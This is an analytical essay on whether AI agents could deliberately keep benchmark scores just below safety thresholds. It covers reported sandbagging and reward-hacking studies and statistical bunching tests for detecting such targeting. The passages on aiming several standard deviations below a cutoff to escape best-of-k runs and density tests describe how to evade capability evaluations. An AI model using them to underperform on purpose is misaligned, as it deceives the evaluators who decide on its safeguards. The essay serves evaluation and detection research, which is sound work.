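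Days later, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold. The company's stock-market filing of 10 November, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), based this decision on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on having observed the required ability in current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, states that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where Anthropic's research is heading.

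No benchmark score settled whether Anthropic's threshold had been crossed. Models had passed the human mark on the company's training-code task by April 2026, but in September Anthropic still found that the threshold had not been crossed. When it changed its answer in November, it relied partly on a forecast. Waiting for a measured doubling would give a clearer answer, but only after research had already accelerated. Using a forecast leaves more time to prepare, but outsiders can test the resulting judgement less easily.

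A developer's actions are also hard to trace back to the threshold. On 30 November, Anthropic announced it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and move more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay a proactive step to meet a higher standard of safety and security. It would therefore be wrong to treat the delay as simply the result of crossing a threshold.

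### Continuous scores and yes-or-no decisions

Replacing pass-or-fail verdicts with continuous scores can change which agents cause concern, but someone still has to decide how high a score is too high. Suppose a developer tests two agents on RE-Bench's seven tasks, with a cutoff of 0.64 on each. The first scores 0.60 on all seven. The second scores 0.70 on three and 0.10 on the other four.

| Measure | First agent | Second agent |
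|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 0% | 43% |
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Only the second agent triggers safeguards if the developer adds them when an agent passes at least 40% of the tasks, and only the first does if the cutoff is an average score of 0.50. The average includes credit for the first agent's seven near misses, but an agent that averages 0.51 would still get safeguards while one that averages 0.49 would not.

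The continuous score has an advantage if the developer publishes it with the threshold, because a reader can then see that 0.49 is close to 0.50 and ask how much the result varies between runs.

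## Could an agent keep its result just below a cutoff?

An average of 0.49 against a threshold of 0.50 can be an ordinary near miss. To get that score on purpose, an agent would need to have a reason to stay below the threshold, know what the threshold is, predict its own score, and control its work well enough to get the score it intends. MLE-bench gives an agent some of these conditions, and RE-Bench gives it others.

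### A reason to stay below

An agent has a reason to underperform if its instructions or training favour a lower score. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) presents a mathematical model of an agent with such a reason. The agent takes a series of tests, which stops early if the agent's danger level reaches a safety threshold. If the agent gains from every further test, it may gain more in total by scoring lower on each one.

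Chan and colleagues tell the agent that it is taking part in MLE-bench, that the benchmark tests the coding ability of agents like itself, and that its goal is the best score possible. The instructions contain nothing about thresholds or the consequences of a high score, but they name the benchmark. A model whose training data included Chan and colleagues' paper could connect the medal rate with the safety policies they wanted it to inform.

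METR has seen models inflate their scores on RE-Bench. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 engaged in reward hacking in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST tasks and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, or in at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in every run. On another task, o3 still planned to cheat in most attempts after METR added instructions against cheating to the prompt. METR thinks the behaviour carried over from training, where high scores were rewarded, because a score on METR's tests brings the model no reward.

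A model with this habit would need a fairly strong reason to do the opposite. But the habit may not protect much, because models have underperformed on question-and-answer tests when researchers warned them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

### Knowledge of the cutoff

MLE-bench's medal thresholds are easy to find because Kaggle's leaderboards and medal rules are public, and Fang and colleagues print many of the resulting cutoffs. Even an agent without internet access might recall the cutoffs, because models may have trained on all of Kaggle's public material. Chan and colleagues found that the base version of GPT-4 could reproduce several rows of data from the well-known Titanic competition.

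Evaluators could make the competitions harder to recognise. To check for memorised solutions, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions without mentioning Kaggle or the competitions' names. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. Hiding the source therefore seems to have little effect on an honest agent's results, although a stronger model than GPT-4o might recognise a competition from its data.

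A model might have access to every medal threshold but not to the total score at which its developer would add safeguards. Leaving that cutoff unstated, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra's debugging test, makes it harder for a model to aim just below it. Publishing the cutoff after testing would help readers, but it might then end up in the training data for the developer's next model.

An agent can learn less about the cutoff from RE-Bench. METR notes that o3 could see the entire scoring function on these tasks, but that function only shows how the agent's work is scored. METR sets a separate cutoff for each task, so an agent that knew the experts' overall average of 0.64 might still not know the cutoff for its task.

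### A forecast of the score

Because MLE-bench's validation server returns no score, the agent has to estimate it by setting aside some of its training data and testing its model on that. Suppose the metric is accuracy, the model's true accuracy is $p$, the agent sets aside $n_v$ examples, and the evaluator's test set has $n_t$. The agent's estimate then typically differs from its test score by about

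$$s = \sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_v} + \frac{1}{n_t}\right)}$$

because chance affects both measurements. In Tabular Playground December 2021, with 400,000 rows on each side and an accuracy of 0.9566, $s$ is about 0.0005. That is a seventh of the gap between the median and bronze thresholds, so an agent could forecast which side of bronze it would land on unless it was very close. With 100 examples on each side and an accuracy of 0.9, $s$ is about 0.04, which would make a forecast almost useless in most competitions. Some of MLE-bench's test sets are even smaller. For a competition on kidney tissue, Chan and colleagues set aside three images.

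The formula also understates the error, because agents usually try many models and keep the one with the best result on their own data. That result is probably partly luck, so the model's test score tends to be lower than its estimate. *ScienceFlow* describes how this gap between validation and test results can misdirect an agent's search. Chan and colleagues saw a related problem when they let GPT-4o run for 100 hours per competition and, every hour, graded the attempt that AIDE chose as the best so far. The number of medals sometimes went down because AIDE did not always choose the best attempt. An agent that cannot tell which of its submissions is best would also struggle to place one just under a cutoff.

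RE-Bench removes most of this uncertainty because agents can check their scores as they work, whereas agents on MLE-bench have to guess theirs. On the kernel task, the main remaining error is variation in timing. A 1% difference between two timings of the same kernel changes its score by less than 0.01 on the logarithmic scale. However, an agent on RE-Bench may have to guess the cutoff, which an agent on MLE-bench can know.

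### Control over the result

Aiming for a particular score could be easier or harder on open-ended tasks than on question sets. Too many strange mistakes on a multiple-choice test may look suspicious, but a kernel of average speed isn't a mistake. An agent that could eventually reach the reference will probably write several slower working kernels along the way, and any of them would pass as honest work.

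Keeping a result just below a cutoff is difficult because progress often comes in large steps. If one change takes a kernel from 4 ms to 2 ms, the agent may never have a result just short of a cutoff at 2.4 ms. Training a classifier usually produces a wider range of results, but the agent doesn't know exactly how each will score on the test.

In a competition like Ko and colleagues' cactus example, almost any very good model lands just below the cutoff, so an agent needs no control over its score to end up there.

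An agent would also have trouble staying just below a cutoff on MLE-bench's total score, because each run covers one competition and the agent normally has no record of how it did on the others. It could keep the total low by failing every competition, but to finish just under 40% it would have to pass roughly the right share without being able to count its passes.

### Noise and repeated runs

Suppose an agent aims for a result that is a distance $m$ below the cutoff, and its actual results vary around that aim in a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The probability that a run crosses the cutoff by accident is

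$$P(\text{cross}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. An agent that aims two standard deviations below the cutoff crosses it in 2.3% of runs. If the evaluator makes $k$ independent runs, the probability that at least one crosses is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - \left(1 - \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right)\right)^k$$

With eight runs, it is about 17% for the same agent.

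| Aim below the cutoff | One run | Three runs | Eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (at the cutoff) | 50% | 88% | 99.6% |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 40% | 75% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 6.7% | 17% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Best-of-k scoring makes it harder for an agent to stay just below a cutoff, because one lucky run is enough to show that it can pass. The best of eight runs is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the agent's typical result. To keep the risk of crossing the cutoff at 2.3%, the agent would have to aim 2.8 standard deviations below it for eight runs, compared with 2 for a single run. The agent also may not know how many runs the evaluator will make.

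The way Chan and colleagues calculate best-of-k shows how much weight one slip can carry. If an agent wins $c$ medals in $n$ runs of a competition, they estimate its chance of winning at least one in $k$ attempts as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

which is one minus the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain no medal. They ran o1-preview 16 times on each competition. If an agent won one accidental medal in 16 runs, its single-attempt rate in that competition would be 1/16, or about 6%, but its best-of-eight rate would be 50%.

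Aiming below the cutoff could greatly reduce an agent's medal rate across the benchmark. An agent that could win bronze in all 75 competitions but always aimed two standard deviations below the bronze cutoff would have an expected medal rate of 2.3% for single attempts and 17% for best-of-eight. An honest agent's rate also rises with more attempts, so the increase alone wouldn't show that the agent was holding back, but it would give the evaluator a better idea of what the agent could do.

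The 17% figure assumes that the runs are independent, but on MLE-bench they are only partly independent because every run of a competition uses the same test set. If those test examples happen to be easy for the agent's models, all eight results will be a little higher than the agent expected, or lower if the examples are hard. If half of the variance comes from such shared errors, the chance of at least one run crossing the cutoff falls to about 12%. If all of it does, the chance is the same as for a single run.

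If an agent aims lower, say three standard deviations below the cutoff, even eight runs would expose it only about 1% of the time. On MLE-bench, that might put its result too far below the cutoff to look like a near miss. On a RE-Bench task where the agent can check its score precisely, three standard deviations might be only a few hundredths of a point. Repeated runs are therefore most useful when the agent is uncertain about its own score, and they offer little protection against an agent that is willing to do badly every time.

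### Models asked for a particular score

In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (November 2026), Gan, Liang and colleagues tested whether models could hit a requested score. Their benchmark, CapLadder, has 1,985 items covering mathematics, code, multiple-choice reasoning and tool use (writing a correctly structured command for another program). In one experiment, they asked models to answer 250 four-option reasoning questions at a given percentage of their ability.

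| Requested share of ability | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% | about 90% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% | about 90% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 89.6% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% | Not reported |
| 20% | 1.2% | Not reported | Not reported |

None of the models came close to following the requests. Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than usual at the 80% and 60% requests, then fell to 22% when a score of about 39% would have been correct. On average, it missed by 23.8 percentage points. The small Qwen model's score barely changed. GPT-5.6 scored 97.2% at the 80% request, and Gan and colleagues stopped testing it after that.

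The sudden fall may occur because a model that receives each question separately has no running total. If it is asked to score 60%, it has no basis for choosing which questions to miss. It can follow a general policy of answering correctly or incorrectly, but hitting a precise percentage would require something like a random choice on each question. Gan and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but their experiment did not test it.

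The lowest scores also contain evidence that the models knew the answers. Suppose a model chooses letter $c$ with probability $q_c$, without regard to which answer is right, and $c$ is correct for a share $p_c$ of questions. Its expected accuracy is

$$E[a] = \sum_c p_c q_c$$

This can't be lower than the smallest $p_c$. In CapLadder's reasoning questions, D is the rarest correct answer, at 23.7%, so a model that always answered D would get almost a quarter right. A score of 1.2% is three correct answers out of 250, so the models must have used what they knew about the correct answers to avoid them. Gan and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of avoidance, though not of intent. A model that stays above 23.7% gives no such evidence. When asked to score 40%, Claude Opus 5 scored 22.4%, which is close enough to 23.7% for guessing to explain it.

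These results show why staying below a cutoff is easier than staying just below it. If the pass mark had been 50%, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would both have failed after the 40% request, which is the aim of sandbagging. But they would have failed by 28 and 37 points, and scores that low are implausible for models that normally get 97% right.

The wording of the request also affected the results. When Gan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to answer as a beginner student, its score fell to 32%, with answers spread over all four letters. This looked more like real weakness, but the researchers had not asked for a score of 32%. The same instruction lowered the small Qwen model's score only to 83.5%.

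### A model trained to hit a score

Gan and colleagues got much closer by training Qwen3.5-4B to imitate a weaker model, with an adjustable setting for how strongly the training affected its answers. They used half the reasoning questions to work out which setting should give which score, then tested the settings on the other half. The model scored 72.2% for a target of 71.1%, and 55.9% for a target of 53.3%. The average miss was 1.9 percentage points.

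That average covers only the requests for 80% and 60% of normal ability. The 40% request was at the edge of the range Gan and colleagues had measured, and the 20% request could not be met because its target was below the 23.7% score from always answering D.

Gan and colleagues, not the model, chose the setting, using the answer key and their measurements of how the score changed with the dial. Their result shows that someone with this information can control a model's score quite precisely, but not that a model could do so on its own. They also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it landed near a requested accuracy. In three versions of this experiment, accuracy moved by no more than one or two points.

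At the most extreme setting, the trained model chose D in up to 97% of its errors on questions it had originally answered correctly. Two Llama models trained in the same way favoured A. Most of the lost accuracy seems to have come from a general bias towards one letter. When Gan and colleagues removed the average bias on fresh questions, one version's accuracy rose from 52.6% to 73.2%.

The bias was much smaller at moderate settings. When the trained model was about as accurate as the weak model it was imitating, it put 46% of these errors on one letter, compared with 27% for the weak model. An evaluator could still see the difference, but it would be less obvious than at 97%.

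The trained model also failed on the wrong questions. Gan and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of six models, each tested at two levels of randomness. They used a standard formula from educational testing:

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $b_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$, and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. The trained model is probably not simply weak, because it did much better than the weak model on hard questions and slightly worse on easy ones, at similar overall accuracy. It solved 41% of the hardest third of questions, compared with the weak model's 15%, and 78% of the easiest third, compared with 83%.

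Individual mistakes were much less revealing. Two people sorted 740 transcripts by type of error without knowing which model had produced them, and the mix of errors on reasoning questions was nearly the same for both models. The letter bias became visible only across many questions. Gan and colleagues also found that someone who knows about this check can make it less effective.

Tool use is probably the part of CapLadder closest to an agent's work, because the model has to write a structured command and has no answer letter to favour. The dial was less accurate there, missing its target by 7.0 points on average. But the trained model's errors closely resembled the weak model's, which made its poor performance more believable. This is a reason for caution about open-ended tasks, which also have no answer letters. The finding comes from one family of models, and a repeat with Llama was inconclusive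 because the weaker Llama model could hardly use tools.

Precise control on one test did not carry over to others. Gan and colleagues took the setting for a 60% score on the reasoning questions and used it unchanged on two public benchmarks. The model scored 17.4 points above its target on one and 11.1 points above on the other. Similarly, what an agent learned about controlling its score in one of MLE-bench's 75 competitions might not help it in the next.

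Gan and colleagues did only one training run per setup, so small differences in these figures may be due to chance. They also trained only open models with at most nine billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a frontier model trained the same way would make more natural mistakes.

### Small models told to underperform

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, April 2026) examines whether a check that clinical psychologists use to detect faked memory loss also works on language models. A patient who remembers nothing should get about half the answers right on a test with two options, so a much lower score suggests that the patient knows the answers and is avoiding them.

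He gave three small models 2,000 difficult questions on physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. Each model answered every question under four sets of instructions, for 24,000 answers in total. In one set, he told the model to underperform deliberately, as if it were much weaker.

Cacioli compared each model's score in each subject with the 10% expected by chance. None of the 12 scores fell significantly below chance when the models were instructed to underperform, and the lowest was 15.6%. On average, accuracy fell by only about six percentage points from the models' honest scores.

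Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored Cacioli's instruction to underperform. In economics, Qwen scored 54.6% normally and 54.8% with the instruction. Llama-3-8B responded mainly by switching to E or F, which together made up 58% of its answers. This raised its accuracy by 32.7 points on physics questions whose correct answer was E.

Cacioli got a much stronger effect by asking for the option least likely to be correct, which lowered Qwen's accuracy in economics to 2.4%. Qwen could therefore identify correct answers and avoid them, but it didn't treat "deliberately underperform" as a request to do so. Llama stayed above chance even with this more specific instruction, so a model may also follow a request to underperform without being able to avoid the right answers reliably.

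Cacioli suggested that larger models might be better at avoiding correct answers, and the scores of 1.2% in Gan and colleagues' study support this. The frontier models could fail on purpose, but they still could not fail by a chosen amount when Gan and colleagues asked for a percentage. How a model responds to these prompts may also be a poor guide to what it would do if it had its own reason to underperform and time to plan.

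### From question sets to machine-learning tasks

CapLadder and Cacioli's test both use short questions, so their results don't show what an agent could do with a whole day, a GPU and a way to measure its progress. The lack of a running total, for example, would matter much less within a single RE-Bench task, where the agent can check its score after every change. The letter bias has no direct equivalent in a kernel or a classifier.

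*ScienceFlow* cites a 2025 study by Ward and colleagues, who showed that agents working on machine-learning engineering tasks could follow instructions to sandbag, or to hide backdoors in their solutions, while evading language models that monitored them. This is more direct evidence that agents can control their results than any multiple-choice test provides, although making a result worse is easier than placing it just below a cutoff.

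### Underperformance that nobody asked for

Evidence that a model can underperform on request is weak evidence that it does so unprompted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023 and summarises two years of this work in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when testers prompted them to. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* compares ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance.

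Anthropic looks for unprompted sandbagging in its own safety tests. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's description of one check in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. The sample included the final model, two versions from partway through training, and a "helpful-only" version, which usually means one trained to follow requests without the normal refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then searched the transcripts for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness, or signs that the model had considered any of these. Comparing versions is useful because a reason to underperform might appear at only some stages of training.

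Anthropic has also included a separate sandbagging assessment in a system card. In July 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment properties". This was a general judgement about the model's behaviour, so it is weaker evidence about sandbagging than the result of a test designed to detect sandbagging.

Evaluators have reported much more cheating that raises scores than deliberate underperformance. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found such cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and METR found it on RE-Bench. But this cheating is easier to find. METR discovered many of its RE-Bench cases by looking at unusually high scores, such as one for a kernel that seemed to take no time to run. A result just below a cutoff doesn't stand out like that. Checking the transcripts may help, but mainly if the model writes about underperforming,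 as models did in some of the question-and-answer experiments.

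## Would continuous scores show that an agent was aiming below a cutoff?

A large collection of continuous scores might reveal that an agent was aiming below a cutoff, though a single near miss doesn't. If far more scores fall just below the bronze threshold than just above it, the threshold itself may be influencing the agent's work. Pass-or-fail results would not show this pattern. Economists have developed methods for finding similar patterns in tax returns, votes and exam marks.

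### Why results should be smooth across a cutoff

On Jigsaw, the competition about abusive comments, the bronze threshold is 0.9864 because the team in roughly 454th place happened to get that score. An agent's results vary with the model it chooses, the random seed and the test examples, none of which depends on the medal rules. An honest agent should therefore score 0.9863 about as often as 0.9865. If an agent scores 0.9863 five times as often, its results are bunching, meaning more of them fall on one side of the cutoff than a smooth distribution would put there.

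McCrary (2007) developed a test for this in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*. The test is meant for studies that compare people just above and just below a cutoff, such as students who narrowly win or miss a scholarship. These comparisons can mislead if people can choose which side they end up on.

One of his invented examples closely resembles sandbagging. A job-training programme accepts only people who earn less than a certain amount, so some who earn a little more switch to part-time work to qualify. In a simulation of 50,000 workers, this left slightly too few people just above the limit and slightly too many just below it.

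McCrary's test estimates how common results are immediately on either side of the cutoff. It sorts the results into narrow bins, none of which includes values from both sides. It then fits a line to the heights of the bins on each side, giving the most weight to those nearest the cutoff, and extends both lines to the cutoff. If the line from below reaches a height of $f_-$ and the line from above reaches $f_+$, the size of the jump is

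$$\theta = \ln f_+ - \ln f_-$$

The jump is zero if the distribution is smooth, negative if results bunch below the cutoff and positive if they bunch above it.

McCrary applied the test to 16,917 popular elections to the US House of Representatives and found no significant jump at the point where a candidate wins (−0.06, standard error 0.11). In 35,052 votes by the House on its own business, he found a jump of 0.52 at 50% support (standard error 0.08), which means that results just above 50% were about 1.7 times as common as results just below. In the narrowest bins, proposals passed by one or two votes 2.6 times as often as they failed by one or two.

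Representatives can make deals with one another, and a bill is more likely to reach a vote when its supporters expect it to pass narrowly. Millions of voters can't coordinate this way. The pattern in the House can arise without cheating, so bunching is better evidence of control over a result than of misconduct.

### Exam marks and tax returns

Bunching at the pass mark revealed deliberate manipulation of scores in New York's Regents Examinations, which students must pass to graduate from high school. The main pass mark was 65 out of 100, and teachers graded exams from their own schools. Students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English and 14 times as likely in history, according to Andrews (2016). Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimate in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would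 have been just below a pass mark.

In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-scoring exams that had narrowly failed, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 teachers from other schools took over the grading, and the manipulation disappeared. These drops are much stronger evidence than the bunch alone. Students could hardly have caused the bunch, because only graders had the chart that converted raw marks into final scores.

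Dee and colleagues also had to allow for spikes in scores that had innocent causes. On some exams, several raw marks convert to the same final score, which makes that score more common. Students who fail can retake an exam until they pass, so the researchers counted only first attempts. Evaluators of AI agents would have a similar problem if they repeated failed runs or kept only the best of several.

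In tax data, bunching depends on how much control people have over the income they report. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) looked for bunching at incomes where the US tax rate on the next dollar changes. He found clear bunching around the first such point of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners, but only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion could explain it. He found bunching at only one other such point, the income at which people start to owe income tax.

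An agent on RE-Bench can check its score as it works, so its control over the result is more like that of a self-employed person filling in a tax return. An agent on MLE-bench has less control, because it submits its predictions without knowing how they will score. McCrary calls this partial manipulation and says it normally leaves no jump in the distribution at the cutoff. If an agent aims two standard deviations below bronze and chance moves its results around that point, the results form a bell curve that passes smoothly through the bronze threshold, so the density test would find no jump there even with a million runs.

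### An invented example with 22 runs

Imagine that an evaluator has run an agent on many competitions and selects the results in a narrow window around bronze. There are 22 of them, 18 below bronze and four at or above it. If each result were equally likely to fall on either side, the probability of at least 18 below would be

$$P = \frac{1}{2^{22}} \sum_{i=18}^{22} \binom{22}{i} = \frac{9{,}109}{4{,}194{,}304} \approx 0.002$$

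This probability is one-sided because only an excess of scores below the cutoff would suggest targeting. It is correct only if the runs are independent and each is equally likely to score on either side of the cutoff, so the evidence may be weaker than it looks.

The first assumption may fail even for an honest agent. Suppose its results follow a normal distribution and bronze is 1.5 standard deviations above its average. Near bronze, better results are rarer, so more results fall just below the cutoff than just above it. If the window extends half a standard deviation on each side, 68% of the honest results in it are below bronze, and the probability that at least 18 out of 22 are below bronze rises from 0.002 to 0.11.

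A narrower window reduces this problem but contains fewer runs. With a tenth of a standard deviation on each side, 54% of the results are below bronze and the probability is 0.006. But only 2.6% of the agent's runs would land in the window, so the evaluator would need about 850 runs to get 22 there, compared with about 160 for the wider window.

McCrary's test can cope with a sloping distribution because it fits a line on each side, but this makes it less precise. Its standard error is approximately

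$$\sigma_\theta = \sqrt{\frac{24}{5}\left(\frac{1}{nhf_+} + \frac{1}{nhf_-}\right)}$$

where $n$ is the total number of results and $h$ is how far from the cutoff the test looks. The terms $nhf_+$ and $nhf_-$ are roughly the numbers of results within that distance on each side. With four and 18, the estimated jump is $\ln(4/18)$, or −1.5, and its standard error is 1.2, so it isn't significant. The factor of 24/5 means that the test needs almost five times as many results as a simple count to be equally precise. Even this calculation is optimistic, because the formula is meant for large samples. The smallest sample in McCrary's simulations had 1,000 observations.

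A benchmark with seven tasks, like RE-Bench, gives an evaluator very little data. If the agent attempts each task once and every result lands in the window, seven out of seven below the cutoff gives a probability of 0.008, but six out of seven gives 0.06, which misses the usual 5% standard. If only four results land in the window, even four out of four below the cutoff gives 0.06.

Repeating each task provides more results, but they are not independent, because all runs of a task have the same starting solution, the same cutoff and often the same difficult step. If most approaches to a kernel stop improving at 2.5 ms and the cutoff is 2.4 ms, eight runs may all narrowly miss it for the same reason.

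The 22 runs in the invented example might come from only three tasks, with all 18 low results from two of them and the four high results from the third. Counted by task, two out of three fall below bronze, and at least that many would do so half the time by chance. A standard approximation gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

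Here $N$ is the total number of runs, $m$ is the number per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same task. Running each of seven tasks eight times gives 56 runs. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 12 independent runs, and with a correlation of 1, as much as seven.

Small samples also make it hard to show that an agent isn't targeting a cutoff. Fitzgerald (2024) ran density tests on data from 36 published studies that compare cases just above and just below a cutoff. In over 44% of the 45 tests, he could not rule out that results were 50% more common just above the cutoff than just below it. By McCrary's formula, ruling out a jump that large would take about 160 results near the cutoff on each side, even if the estimated jump were zero.

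### The shape of the undistorted distribution

Finding a jump at the cutoff is easier than estimating how many results an agent held below it. To estimate that number, an evaluator must work out how the results would have been distributed if the cutoff had made no difference. *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, a World Bank guide for economists, describes the usual method, which is to leave out the results in a window around the cutoff, fit a smooth curve to the rest and extend the curve across the window. Compared with this curve, the observed results should show an excess on one side of the cutoff and a shortage on the other.

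Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, object that the part of the curve inside the window is an assumption. Economists use bunching to estimate an elasticity, $e$, the percentage by which reported income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra dollar. Suppose that people keep a share $\rho_1$ of each extra dollar below an income $K$ and a smaller share $\rho_2$ above it. In a standard model, the share of people who report exactly $K$ is

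$$B = \int_{K/\rho_1^{\,e}}^{K/\rho_2^{\,e}} \phi(\eta)\, d\eta$$

where $\eta$ is what a person would earn without the tax and $\phi$ describes how common each such income is. The data provide $B$, but $e$ and $\phi$ are both unknown.

In one of their examples, the tax rate rises from 0 to 16% at an income of 20,000 dollars. With an elasticity of 0.2, people who would otherwise have earned between 20,000 and about 20,700 dollars bunch at 20,000. With an elasticity of 0.8, the range extends to about 23,000 dollars and is about four times as wide. The same number of people bunch in both cases if the wider range has a quarter as many people per dollar. Blomquist and colleagues prove that, with no restriction on the distribution, the data are compatible with any elasticity above zero.

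The uncertainty is also large in practice. Saez's method gave an elasticity of 0.157 for US tax returns from the 1960s, using a window of $2,000 on each side. If the only assumption is that the distribution inside the window stays between its heights at the two edges, the elasticity could be anything from 0 to 0.385. With a $4,000 window, the range is 0 to 1.516.

The number of held-back runs in the invented example is just as uncertain. If an honest agent would have had 11 results below bronze and 11 at or above it, this agent moved seven below; if the split would have been 15 and seven, it moved three, and if 18 and four, none. Blomquist and colleagues accept that bunching can show that people respond at all, provided that a definite share of them report exactly the same income and the undistorted distribution is continuous. An agent's results are usually spread over a range, so even the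 conclusion that it responded can depend on the shape assumed for the undistorted distribution.

Song (2024) shows that researchers can recover the size of a response if the undistorted distribution is analytic, which means its curve is so smooth that any one stretch determines the rest. The results outside the window would then fix the shape inside it. It is unclear why an AI agent's results would be this smooth, especially when a single discovery can double a kernel's speed. Weaker assumptions about the shape give only a range of possible sizes.

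The World Bank guide also assumes that people who move below the cutoff come from close to it. This is plausible for a worker who gives up a few hours, but an agent that could win gold and deliberately misses bronze has moved much further. If it does this only on some runs, the missing results are around gold, where the evaluator may not look. If it does this on every run, the evaluator has no results from its full effort to use in estimating what the distribution would otherwise have been.

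### Honest causes of near misses

An agent can repeatedly score below a cutoff without aiming to. This can happen when many entrants tie at the top of the leaderboard, as in the aerial cactus competition, where anything short of a perfect score misses bronze. It can also happen when scores cluster because many Kaggle entrants start from the same public code. If a medal threshold is just above such a cluster, an agent that finds the same standard method will also score just below the threshold.

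Early stopping can also leave results just short of the cutoff. If a task's first good solution is slightly worse than the cutoff, a scaffold that ends runs early or an agent that gives up after a few failed attempts to improve will produce many near misses.

An agent's scores may plateau even while it keeps working. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a test in which an agent system called Autoresearch tried to improve the training of a small language model. Starting from an already strong solution, it ran 100 experiments without finding an improvement it could accept. A team of agents running on the same underlying model started from the same solution and found seven improvements. If a cutoff had been set just beyond that starting point, Autoresearch would have stayed short of it, although nothing in the account suggests it was holding back.

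An agent might also misunderstand what a cutoff means. Gelber, Jones and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets*. The earnings of people who draw US Social Security pensions while still working bunch below the points where the programme starts to reduce benefits, although its later adjustments should have pushed many of them to earn more. An agent that reads a threshold in its instructions as a limit may likewise stay below it without trying to conceal anything.

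Evaluators can test some of these explanations with false cutoffs, values where nothing depends on the result. If an agent's scores also pile up below 0.90 or 0.95 in competitions where neither is a medal threshold, the medal rules are probably not the cause. Round numbers are useful false cutoffs because people bunch there too, as Dube, Manning and Naidu found in records of hourly wages in *Monopsony and Employer Misoptimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*. If the real cutoff is no different from 19 false ones, it has a one in 20 chance of showing the largest jump. This is a rough guide, since neighbouring cutoffs share some of the same runs.

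If many unrelated models get stuck just below the same cutoff, the task is the most likely reason. If only one does, it is somewhat more likely to be aiming below the cutoff, but it may just tend to use a method that stops improving there. Models with similar training might also share a tendency to hold back, so similar scores among them don't fully rule out that explanation.

Evaluators should also measure the distance to the cutoff in units of seed noise. They can retrain the agent's final solution with several random seeds and calculate the standard deviation, $s_{\text{seed}}$, of the scores. The distance is then

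$$d = \frac{c - x}{s_{\text{seed}}}$$

where $c$ is the cutoff and $x$ is the average score of the retrained solution, on a scale where higher is better. If the solution averages 0.0001 below bronze and retraining typically changes its score by 0.002, $d$ is only 0.05. The agent could not have placed an individual result so precisely, and another seed might have won the medal. If a kernel is 0.05 below the cutoff and repeated timings vary by 0.01, $d$ is 5, so noise is unlikely to explain the miss. That leaves a plateau and deliberate targeting as possible reasons. Gao and colleagues' system uses similar reasoning when it repeats any improvement that falls within the measured noise on a second seed before accepting it.

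It also matters whether the agent could have known the cutoff, which is more likely on MLE-bench than on RE-Bench. If the agent had no way of knowing it, scores bunched just below the cutoff probably have a cause other than deliberate underperformance.

### Bunching above a cutoff

An agent that stops once it has passed produces the opposite pattern. In one of METR's tasks, the agent has to make a trading program 30 times as fast. An agent that knows this target has good reason to keep working at 29 times and to submit at 31. So many runs that would have ended just below the target end just above it, and the jump $\theta$ is positive.

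Stopping just above a speedup of 30 is reasonable if the instructions ask only for 30, but a result of 31 doesn't show whether the agent could have reached 60. Results can also bunch above a cutoff because of reward hacking, or because an evaluator repeats failed runs. None of these explanations suggests that the agent was trying to fail.

The two patterns can cancel each other out. McCrary gives the example of teachers who raise some failing marks above a pass mark and lower an equal number of passing marks below it. The density test then shows no jump. An evaluator who combines results from several models could likewise miss both patterns if one model stops as soon as it passes and another stays just below the cutoff. Testing each model separately is safer but leaves fewer runs for each test.

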